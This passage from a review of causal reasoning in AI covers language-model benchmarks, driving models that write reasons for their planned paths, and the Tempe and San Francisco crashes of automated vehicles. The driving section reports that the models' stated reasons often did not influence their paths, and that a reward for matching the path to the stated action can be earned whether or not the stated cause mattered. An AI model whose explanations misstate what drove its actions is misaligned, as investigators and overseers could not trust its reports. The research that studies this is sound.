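| Olmo 3.1 32B on CLadder | 63.9 | 78.0 (Dai and colleagues) |

Chen and colleagues also got only 52.8 per cent from GPT-4o with a plain prompt. The 75.8 per cent came from a prompt that led the model through the steps of a causal analysis. Several models reached about 90 per cent with a more elaborate procedure, in which they check their work and go back if they find a mistake. The Olmo figures on CLadder also weaken the contamination argument, because Clarke and colleagues chose models that were unlikely to have seen the dataset.

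The prompt may not be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 50 per cent even with reasoning. It would be very strange, though, if they were worse than GPT-4o, a much older model, at following a chain of at most nine events. A model that gives the same answer to every question also scores 50 per cent, and GPT-4o mini did this on four of the five question types in tests by Chen and colleagues. CounterBench's wording is another possible explanation. Dai and colleagues point out that the benchmark relies on an unstated convention about what "causes" means. In ordinary English, "Blaf causes Ziklo" doesn't imply that Ziklo always follows Blaf, or that it never happens otherwise. A model that reads it that way has no firm basis for either answer.

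CounterBench must also contain surface patterns, because a forest given only surface features scored 79.1 per cent on it. One may be the word "or", which was among the forest's inputs. If either of two causes is enough for an event, the event can still occur when one of them is missing, so "or" makes a yes answer more likely. Clarke and colleagues do not make clear whether this forest was trained on CLadder or CounterBench, but in either case the patterns predict CounterBench's answers.

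One of their own results counts against the claim that nothing learned from CLadder carries over. The four open models scored about 50 per cent on CounterBench before training on 4,000 CLadder questions, and between 59 and 72 per cent afterwards. They may have learned to reason better, or learned patterns that the two tests share. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping secret the programs that generate such tests. If the programs are public, they say, testers should always compare a language model with a simple classifier trained on the same public data, which would at least show how much of the model's score the classifier can't account for.

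### When correlation gives the wrong answer

A test is more informative when the shortcut and the correct method lead to different answers. Dai and colleagues split their questions by whether correlation was enough to answer them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was right on 48.6 per cent of questions about average treatment effects when correlation was enough and 17.8 per cent when it was not. For the effect of a treatment on those who received it, the figures were 46.5 and 6.0 per cent. The harder questions probably also need more arithmetic, so confusion about causes may not account for the whole difference.

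*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. One pair asks whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no) and whether the monsoon causes both (yes). The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on one question from each pair and tested it on the other. If the model had learned only to connect certain events with a certain answer, it would get the test questions wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each of the three causal structures the questions covered.

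| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Answers with written reasoning | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Written reasoning, gradually withdrawn | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

Training on answers alone made almost no difference to the scores. It didn't push them below 50 per cent either, so the model was not simply copying the answer to the nearest training question. Training on written reasoning helped a great deal, but some of what the model learned was still superficial. When Wang and colleagues put irrelevant text before the reasoning in the training examples, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points with full written reasoning and by 9 points when they gradually withdrew the reasoning. The questions leave out the causal structure, so the test measures recall of facts, such as whether umbrella sales cause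 traffic jams, as well as reasoning.

Larger models make similar mistakes in ordinary prose. *CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, asked models to rewrite 2,377 short stories as they would have gone if one event had been different. Frontier models scored 53.94 per cent on average. In one story, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence and clouds hide a comet. Asked what would have happened if he had played the music, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sky was clear. In another story, a surgeon sees a broken thigh bone and schedules an operation. Asked what would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy instead, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the story without the fracture.

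In both cases, the model changed the past to fit the new event, when it should have kept everything that the event did not affect. Raghavan and colleagues worded their requests to make this clear, but a model could still have taken "rewrite" as a request for a plausible new story. These models are also no longer the latest. The mistake would still matter in an accident investigation. If someone asks whether a car would have stopped at a lower speed, and the model also changes the road from wet to dry, its answer won't show whether the lower speed would have been enough.

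### Finding the cause by experiment

All these tests describe the events, and often their causes, in the question, but an investigator usually has to discover what matters. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output has dropped. A language model has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. In each experiment, it can set any of about 25 controls and see the results for a new batch of 400 units. The names are realistic, but the program assigns the controls' causal roles at random, so general knowledge is an unreliable guide.

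A model succeeds if it recommends a repair that recovers at least 90 per cent of the best possible improvement and gives a largely correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra did both in 43 per cent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open model succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent.

A model could not reach 43 per cent by repeating causal facts, because the relevant facts differ in every simulated system. Relying on correlation would also mislead a model in some of the systems. In one kind, a control's correlation with output favours turning it the wrong way, much as the raw crash rates in the brake-or-swerve example favoured braking. GPT-6 Astra repaired 56 per cent of these. Its repair rate was 83 per cent when the cause was hidden and only one control could reach it.

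Every model did poorly on more complicated faults. When two independent causes each explained part of the loss, GPT-6 Astra repaired 6 per cent of the systems, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 2 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol repaired none. Results were about as poor when a treatment helped one group and harmed another. Models almost always recommended a working repair once they had tried it. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right setting or combination.

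A successful repair did not always mean that the model had understood the fault. Averaged over all nine kinds of system, GPT-6 Astra's repair worked about 53 per cent of the time. In roughly 10 per cent of cases, it fixed the system but its account of the causes was too inaccurate to pass. A crash investigator would need an accurate account as well as a working repair.

Skill at investigating doesn't always go with skill at answering questions. A second set of tasks included questions that already specified what to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96 per cent of these correctly, although it could hardly repair anything, while GPT-6 Astra answered only 62 per cent correctly. GPT-6 Astra's low score may be due to the software around the model, which split the work into planning, analysis and interpretation stages. On harder tasks in the same set, it scored 41 per cent with that software and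 77 per cent with a simpler design. As with CounterBench, how testers use a model can matter as much as which model they choose.

### Knowing when the data cannot answer

Many causal questions cannot be answered from the available data, as when nobody recorded the severity of the emergencies in the crash log. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests whether models recognise such questions. A program creates a hidden causal model, a story that describes it and a table of data. The language model being tested can write and run code to analyse the data. For some questions, the correct response is to decline to answer.

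In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Subsoil permeability, which isn't in the data, affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion. A model has to identify which variables an analyst should not adjust for when estimating the effect of irrigation on erosion, or answer that the data can't determine the effect.

All twelve models that Leban and colleagues tested worked out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. They differed much more in judging what the graph allows. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1 per cent of those in a realistic exam and 90.4 per cent of those in a harder one. Gemma 4 26B, the weakest model, passed 59.2 and 47.4 per cent.

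The most common reasoning error was claiming that the data could determine an effect when they could not. The models usually made this error because of an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment, as the subsidy does. The subsidy can reveal the effect of irrigation on farmers whose decision to irrigate depends on it, but without further assumptions it doesn't reveal the average effect on all farmers. Even models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

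The models also understated the uncertainty in their estimates. Ranges that should have contained the true effect 95 per cent of the time did so less often. In three quarters of the misses, the range was centred close to the true effect but too narrow to include it. GPT-6 Astra made the best yes-or-no judgments in the harder exam but came fourth overall because of this weakness. A safety engineer who relied on such an estimate would often have roughly the right number, but too little warning of how wrong it might be.

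### Does practice help?

Training can improve causal reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, but the gains are modest and depend on how varied the training questions are. Dai and colleagues generated 66,603 questions of 18 types, written as formulas, computer code and stories, and trained three small open models on worked answers from larger ones. On seven benchmarks not used in training, average scores rose from 58.4 to 68.1 per cent for Qwen3-4B, from 59.6 to 68.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 56.8 to 62.0 for Olmo 3 7B.

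Narrower training was less useful. Another training set, derived from CLadder by other researchers, raised Qwen3-4B's score on CLadder from 71.2 to 82.0 per cent but lowered its average over the seven benchmarks to 53.6. Clarke and colleagues warn about this kind of improvement. Models gained about 20 points on questions in the format they had trained on, but only about 8 points when the same kinds of question appeared in a different format.

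Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) made the exercises in *CauSim* by having a language model write programs that simulate small causal systems, with four-letter nonsense names for the variables. Running a program with one value changed gives the correct answer to a causal question. Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempted the questions and then trained on its own correct solutions. It had to predict every variable, so lucky guesses were rare.

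Its score on new systems of the same kind rose from 14.7 to 39.2 per cent. On systems with medical content, which it had not trained on, it rose from 18.3 to 31.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 44.7 and 60.9 per cent on the same two tests. The training therefore helped on a new subject, but it didn't make up for a weaker starting point. Qwen3-4B, a newer model of similar size, scored 39.6 per cent on the medical systems without any of this training. Astorga and colleagues caution that their results don't guarantee that a model has learned causal mechanisms that hold under all conditions.

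They say causal reasoning is difficult for language models, while in mathematics the models have surpassed human performance, and they attribute part of this gap to training data. A program can check many mathematical answers, so developers can reward a model for getting them right. Developers can't check counterfactual answers about real cases this way, but a simulator can produce both the actual and the counterfactual outcome.

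Current models' strength in mathematics is also a reason to think they may be able to follow CounterBench's short chains of events. Once someone has written down a complete causal model, working out its consequences is a mathematical problem, often an easy one. Most of the difficulty in ACED and CausalDS comes before this point, when a language model has to decide which experiment to run or whether the data support any answer. Mathematical skill helps less with these decisions because they depend on facts about a particular system.

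## Do driving models act on what matters in the scene?

The driving models that outside researchers have tested can plan accurate paths without reliably identifying the objects that should affect those paths. Some of the models also generate reasons for their actions. Training on reasons seems to improve their driving somewhat, but the reason a model generates may have little effect on its path. All this evidence comes from small research models, so it is a weak guide to the systems companies use to carry passengers.

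### A path and a reason

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model also produces an action, which for a car is a planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one such model. It receives the last two seconds of video from two front-facing cameras, along with the car's recent motion. Its vision-language part writes a short reason, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A second, smaller network then generates the path for the next six seconds. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them over several rounds until they form a smooth sequence of accelerations and turns. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the reason.

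*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that, while drawing the path, the second network can use everything the first part has stored about the images, the car's motion and the written reason. The reason can therefore influence the path, but the network can also plan directly from the images without using the reason.

Agreement between a model's stated reason and its planned path is hard to interpret because the images are a confounder that affects both. A model shown a red light may write that it is stopping for the light and also plan a stop, without using the sentence to make the plan. To test whether the reason affects the path, researchers have to replace the sentence and keep the images the same.

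*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) makes a related distinction between plausible explanations, which sound reasonable, and faithful ones, which cite things that were necessary for the model's output. The explanation "I braked for the cyclist" is therefore faithful only if the car would not have braked without the cyclist.

### Training on chains of causation

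NVIDIA's researchers found several faults in the written reasons used to train earlier driving models. Some reasons were vague, such as advice to be cautious, and others were background facts like sunny weather. Some included events from later in the video because the labeller had watched the whole clip, and a model can't learn to act on something that hasn't happened yet.

Their remedy, which they call chain of causation, is a fixed procedure for writing the reasons. Labellers find the moment about half a second before the driver changes what the car is doing. They list everything visible in the previous two seconds that could have influenced the driver. They then choose the driver's decision from a closed list, with at most one decision about speed and one about steering, and write a sentence connecting it to its causes. The rules favour the immediate cause, which for a car third in a queue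 is the stopped car ahead, not the red light. The dataset has 700,000 video clips. Models such as GPT-5 labelled most of them, and people checked roughly a tenth.

The procedure prevents some obvious mistakes, but its labels are still judgments about recordings. No one tested whether the driver would have braked without the pedestrian there. If the driver was reacting to something outside the camera's view, the label is wrong and the model learns the wrong cause.

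The researchers compared their model with one trained on the same clips without the reasons. Each model proposed six paths for a recorded scene, and the researchers measured the average distance between the closest one and the human driver's path. Training on reasons cut this distance from 0.99 to 0.87 metres in difficult scenes and from 0.83 to 0.79 metres in ordinary ones. The researchers also had both models drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios.

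| Result in simulation | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the drivable area (%) | 17 ± 3 | 11 ± 2 |
| Scenarios with a close encounter (%) | 4 ± 3 | 3 ± 2 |
| Kilometres between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| The same, counting only close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The model trained on reasons probably stays on the road more often. *Alpamayo-R1* also reports a 25 per cent reduction in close encounters, but this is a fall from 4 to 3 per cent, which is smaller than the margin of error. The last row shows almost no difference. As in the earlier tests of vehicle planners, the simulated road users did not react to the car.

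The researchers then trained a small version of the model further with reinforcement learning. At first they rewarded reasons that another AI model scored as close to the labelled ones. Later they also rewarded safe paths and actions that matched the stated reasons.

| Rewards | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Path matches the stated action (%) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 62 | 6.9 |
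| Good reasons | 4.5 | 53 | 5.8 |
| Good reasons and matching paths | 4.5 | 85 | 6.2 |
| Good reasons, matching paths and safety | 4.4 | 83 | 3.7 |

When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the reasons improved but the model followed them less often. Rewarding a match between the path and the stated action corrected this, but that reward doesn't depend on the stated cause. A model that writes that it is slowing for a cyclist, and then slows, gets the reward even if it would have slowed on an empty road. Close encounters fell most when the researchers rewarded safe paths directly.

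### Which objects matter?

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, test whether models can tell which objects affect a car's driving. They sort the visible objects in each scene into three kinds:

- An active object is affecting the car. If it had been absent for the past two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or heading would now be different.
- A dormant object has no effect yet, but could have one within half a second through a single realistic change.
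- A distractor is visible but is neither active nor dormant.

Suppose a car is approaching a junction with a green light, a pedestrian standing by the crossing and a car parked on the right shoulder. The light is active because it is the reason the car keeps going. The pedestrian is dormant because she isn't affecting the car now but would if she stepped into the road. The parked car is a distractor because it has no bearing on what the moving car does.

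The benchmark has 7,285 questions about scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. Some are about which object is constraining the car, and others are about whether removing an object would change how the car drives. The answer can depend on how the causes are connected. If a car is waiting behind another at a red light, removing the car in front would not let the waiting car go, because the light would still be red. Turning the light green would let both cars go. A model that treats each object separately will get one of these questions wrong.

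Chembu and colleagues gave the questions to ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models, mostly with about 8 billion parameters. Guessing would score 45.8 per cent, since most questions are yes-or-no and the rest have four options. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model with extra training on physical scenes, scored highest, at 70.6 per cent. Four driving models scored worse than guessing.

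OmniDrive scored 24 per cent, about half of what random guessing would get on the yes-or-no questions alone. A model can score this low by being consistently wrong or by giving answers that the scoring program can't read, which the benchmark counts as errors. A low score may therefore reflect trouble with the answer format as well as ignorance of causes.

A tendency to favour one answer can also distort scores near the middle. Orion got 78 per cent of questions about distractors right but only 30 per cent of those about active objects. A model that usually answered that an object made no difference would produce this pattern. Orion's written reasoning also scored lowest of all the models, at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2. On average, the models did worse on questions about association (44 per cent) than on questions about interventions (60) or counterfactuals (55), the reverse of what Pearl's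 ladder would suggest. Chembu and colleagues attribute this to a single type of question, on which some models were biased towards one answer.

### What driving training costs

Developers often build a driving model by training a general-purpose model further on driving. Chembu and colleagues compared four such models with the general-purpose models they came from, and all four did worse on causal questions. The drop ranged from 2 percentage points for OpenREAD to 34 for Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model.

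Chembu and colleagues attribute the range to the rewards used in training. OpenREAD and another model, UniDrive-VLA, both started from Qwen3-VL-8B, yet OpenREAD finished 9 points ahead. They say the largest losses came from rewards that tied a model's reasoning to paths like those in its training data, and the smallest from rewards that graded its answers separately. Their explanation is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. Alpamayo-1.5 might also have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected form, which would lower its score without any loss of causal knowledge.

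Driving training also changed the kind of mistake models made. The general-purpose models scored an average of 6.5 points higher on distractors than on active objects, so they tended to overlook causes, which in traffic could lead to a missed hazard. The driving models scored 6.8 points higher on active objects than on distractors, so they more often treated a conspicuous but irrelevant object as a cause, which could lead to braking for a parked van.

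### Good answers and good paths

A model could answer questions badly and still respond correctly to the road. To check, Chembu and colleagues measured the distance between each model's planned path and the path the human driver took over the next three seconds. They also prepared 1,000 alternative paths for scenes that a question had changed, for instance by supposing that the light was red. The table gives results for five of the models, with interventional changes in the last column.

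| Model | Correct answers (%) | Path error in the actual scene (m) | Path error in the changed scene (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6 | 1.79 | 3.46 |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 69.3 | 1.27 | 5.69 |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9 | 0.68 | 2.90 |
| WiseAD | 39.4 | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 36.9 | 1.31 | 2.70 |

UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths in the actual scenes but ranked seventh at answering questions. Across all 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was close to zero (−0.1), but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. A correlation across models also can't show whether any one model uses its causal knowledge to plan.

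The changed scenes come closer to testing this. Most models kept to their original path, swerved wildly or stopped. Chembu and colleagues report that only WiseAD adjusted its paths in proportion to the change, even though it answered only 39 per cent of the questions correctly. This supports their conclusion that answering questions and planning are largely separate in these models.

Two features of the test may make the path errors look worse than they are. The alternative paths used as references are synthetic, because nobody can record what a driver would have done in a scene that never happened. An AI system proposed each path, and a program checked that it was physically possible and avoided collisions. But there is often more than one safe response, and a model that chose to change lanes would have a large error if the reference path involved braking instead. The test also described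 the change only in text, while the camera images still showed the original scene. If the text describes a red light and the image shows a green one, there is some reason for a driving model to rely on the image.

On a single scene, Chembu and colleagues also replaced each model's reasoning with text that called for different manoeuvres. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same whichever of its other inputs they hid, and OpenREAD's stayed the same whenever it had the images. They concluded that the stated reasons did not influence the path for the four models tested on this scene.

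This is the right experiment because it directly manipulates the model's stated reason. If the result held generally, a crash investigator could not assume that such a model's stated reason caused its action. But one scene can't show how often this happens, and the reasons may matter more when the images leave the right action unclear.

### Teaching a model to ask "what if?"

Some researchers hope to connect reasoning and action by having the model check its plan. *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding et al., 2025) points out that most driving models describe what they perceive and what they plan to do but rarely check whether the planned action is safe. The paper presents a model that examines its planned actions and can revise them before the car carries them out.

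Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, object that much of the work described as counterfactual is really about interventions, because the model predicts what would happen if it acted differently in the present scene. They wanted to know how a model handles a question about a past accident, namely whether it would have happened without its cause.

They collected 8,005 videos of crashes and normal driving, filmed from cars, and trained two versions of each of five small open models to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. Both versions first stated whether there was an accident, whether the model's own car was involved and what had happened. One version then wrote a what-if question and its answer before choosing, such as whether there would have been a collision if the pedestrian had not crossed against the signal. A larger AI model wrote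 the training examples. When people checked 100 of them, 14 had serious errors or described objects that weren't there.

The what-if step made most of the models more cautious. With it, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's share of right choices rose from 22 to 46 per cent in videos that called for a stop, but fell from 59 to 45 per cent in those that called for keeping speed.

The what-if step made the model more likely to report an accident but apparently no better at recognising one. The share of real accidents it reported rose from 61 to 76 per cent, while the share of normal videos in which it wrongly reported an accident rose from 51 to 67 per cent. The gap between the two rates was about 10 points before the step was added and about 8 points after.

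In a separate test on normal driving, versions of the same model with the what-if step chose to stop or slow down in 61 to 69 per cent of videos, compared with 12 to 25 per cent without it. The ranges cover three training methods, two of which used reinforcement learning, so rewarding correct decisions did not eliminate the extra braking. Needless braking can also be dangerous, as in the earlier example of a car that stops abruptly on a busy highway.

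Oh and Lee tested whether writing about collisions had simply primed the model to brake. They added either alarming or harmless text to videos of normal driving. The versions with the what-if step braked more often after the harmless text than after the alarming text, so hazard words alone can't explain the shift.

Oh and Lee found a similar shift in ordinary driving, using an existing set of what-if training data. In 1,676 recordings where the human driver's path moved at least half a metre sideways, a model trained without the what-if data planned such a movement 19 per cent of the time, and a model trained with it did so 6 per cent of the time. Most recorded driving is straight, so a model can reduce its average path error by steering less. This may explain some of the improvements that other researchers credit to training on what-if data.

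### Hiding the cause of an accident

In their most direct test of causal understanding, Oh and Lee edited scenes from just before a collision. They hid either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a random patch of background, and counted how often people's and models' decisions changed. If a decision depends on the cause, hiding the cause should change it most often. People changed their decisions far more often when the cause was hidden than when anything else was. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed in three of the models.

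| Model | Cause hidden | Irrelevant object hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | 40.8 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| InternVL2-2B with what-if step | 45.1 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B with what-if step | 52.4 | 54.6 | 51.9 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B with what-if step | 50.8 | 51.9 | 51.3 |

InternVL2-2B was slightly more sensitive to the cause, as was VideoLLaMA2-7B before it learned to generate what-if questions. These differences are small compared with how often decisions changed overall. Hiding a random patch of background changed roughly 40% of decisions, and about half in the two larger models with the what-if step.

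Such unstable decisions suggest that the models could hardly do the task. Half the test videos called for keeping speed, so a program that always kept its speed would be right 50 per cent of the time. The published rates for each decision imply that the five models were right on between 42 and 53 per cent of the videos, with or without the what-if step. A model whose decisions depend so little on what the video shows can't respond selectively to the cause of an accident. Some of the changes in its decisions may also be due to chance, since the comparison did not include running the same unedited video twice.

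The experiment is good evidence that writing out counterfactuals does not by itself give a weak model causal understanding, but it is less informative about models that already drive well. It also tests an indirect way of improving a driver's choices, since those depend on the effects of interventions. The forward-looking what-if training that Peng and colleagues propose is more relevant to those choices, although the loss of sideways movements suggests that it can also make a model too passive.

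### Weak vision, small models and missing systems

Some of these failures may be failures of perception. A model that doesn't detect a pedestrian can't infer what she might cause, however well it reasons. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the model missed construction barriers and described the scene as normal driving. Reinforcement learning corrected the error.

Oh and Lee estimated which parts of the image the models' words depended on and compared them with a box around the object that caused the accident. The overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was only about 8 to 20 per cent, and was almost the same with and without the what-if step. These estimates are rough, and the overlap can be small even when a model has found the right object, especially if the object is small. Still, the result fits the explanation that the models often missed the cause of the accident.

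Accurate paths are not good evidence that a model perceives the scene well. Oh and Lee cite studies in which models planned competitive paths using the car's own motion and its navigation instructions, without any images. This is another example of causal confusion, like the earlier one involving the dashboard brake light.

Weak vision is unlikely to explain everything, though. Chembu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to draft the causal graph for each scene. They gave it images with the objects already marked, maps of the scene from above, and the position and speed of each vehicle and pedestrian. Human reviewers still had to correct 46 per cent of its graphs. Nine in ten of those corrections changed whether an object was active, dormant or a distractor, so most of the errors were about which of the marked objects mattered. The most common correction reclassified a supposed cause as a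 distractor. Chembu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have contributed to the errors, and Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model.

The losses from driving training also need a different explanation, because each driving model and the general-purpose model it came from answered questions about the same images. The driving training may have damaged the model's vision, its reasoning or its ability to answer in the right format. Researchers could distinguish vision problems from the others by replacing the images with a verified description of the scene. If the model's answers improved greatly, poor vision was the main problem.

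The models' size is another possible explanation. Oh and Lee's models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and much larger language models are far better at causal questions in text. In NVIDIA's driving tests, too, a model with 7 billion parameters had 11 per cent less path error than one with half a billion. But making a model larger doesn't necessarily fix the problems Oh and Lee found, since the shift towards braking was strongest in their two largest models.

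A car also needs a model small enough to respond quickly. NVIDIA aims for a new plan about every tenth of a second, during which a car at 14 metres per second travels 1.4 metres. A large language model that reasons at length before answering would be far too slow to choose between braking and swerving, although it could help to train a smaller model or study the crash afterwards. The limits of small models therefore partly determine what a car can use in an emergency.

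Neither study covers the closed systems that companies use to drive passengers. These may be larger, have better sensors or use separate safety checks, so results from open research models may not apply to them. Oh and Lee limit their conclusions to open models because some of their measurements require access to a model's internal probabilities. But the test that hides the cause of an accident from the model requires only the model's decisions, so a company could run it on its own system and publish the results without revealing how the system works.

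## What do crashes of automated vehicles show?

Outside researchers rarely get to test the systems that carry passengers, but investigators can obtain a car's logs after a crash. Two crashes, one in Tempe, Arizona, and one in San Francisco, have unusually full public records. In both, the software failed to work out where a pedestrian was or would go, and rules written by engineers then made the outcome worse. A better causal model would probably have helped in both cases, but so would much simpler changes. Neither crash is typical of automated driving today. Waymo's driverless taxis crash much less often than human drivers in the same areas.

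### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was approaching at 44 mph, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The table shows how the software labelled her from then on and where it expected her to go.

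| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
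| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with the same label. Whenever Herzberg's label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. When it labelled her "other", it treated her as stationary. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for more than a moment, it assumed that she was travelling along her lane like ordinary traffic. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it did not predict that she would be in the car's way.

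The software never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for jaywalkers. Even with the correct classification, the software would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could have predicted from her speed and direction that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian over time.

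The software planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds it calculated that it no longer could. A rule then kept it from braking for the next second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They expected the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, another rule allowed the software to brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within a set braking limit. It couldn't, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

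The logs can be used to estimate roughly how much these rules worsened the crash. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). Tempe police found that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If it had braked that hard after a lag of 0.3 seconds, it would have reached the point of impact at about 20 mph. Herzberg might also have had time to walk out of its path.

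The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car. The two companies thought that the radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could not handle commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to pass, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed in these simulations that the sensors worked perfectly.

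The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber, which had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked the recordings that would have shown an operator looking away.

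### San Francisco, 2023

The other crash involved a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs it from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The technical report is heavily redacted in places, and Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the company as favorably as possible.

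On the evening of 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car predicted that she would be out of its lane in time and accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing in front of it. She left the lane but then stopped in the next one, in front of the Nissan, because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

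The Cruise software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. About two seconds later, the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The impact sent her into the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it. According to Exponent, the car would have missed her if it had started to brake at that moment. But it had stopped tracking her continuously, and it did not send a braking command until half a second later. It hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

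The car stopped less than two seconds after the impact. Its collision detection system relied on the software's estimate of her position just before the impact, when the car's own body was partly hiding her from its laser sensors. The system wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car. The car therefore began to pull over to reach a stable stop out of traffic. Engineers call such a stop a "minimal risk condition", though it does not guarantee the lowest risk. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move.

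The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body held the car back, so one wheel began to spin. The software registered a fault in the car's motion and stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

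Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. Koopman finds no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services, although a bystander did. Cruise's first report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

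### Which failures would a causal model have prevented?

| Failure | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Unstable labels, never "pedestrian" | Lost track of the woman, misread the impact, did not recognise her legs |
| Causal modelling | Treated a new label as a new object, with no past movement | Ignored a likely collision in the next lane, did not infer that the woman might be under the car |
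| Engineers' rules | One-second delay, no hard braking just to soften an impact | Pulled over without waiting for remote staff |
| Company oversight | One unsupervised operator, no backup braking | No safety driver, poor communication after the crash, incomplete disclosure |

The software in the Tempe crash made a basic causal error. It discarded Herzberg's earlier positions when its label for her changed, even though a label has no effect on how an object moves. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's estimate that the revised system would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which is plausible because she was in view for 5.6 seconds.

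The change did not require a sophisticated understanding of causes. A model that had learned only associations could have predicted the crossing from an unbroken record of her positions, because people halfway across a road usually keep going. The Tempe crash is therefore better evidence of bad engineering than of a general limit on learning from correlations.

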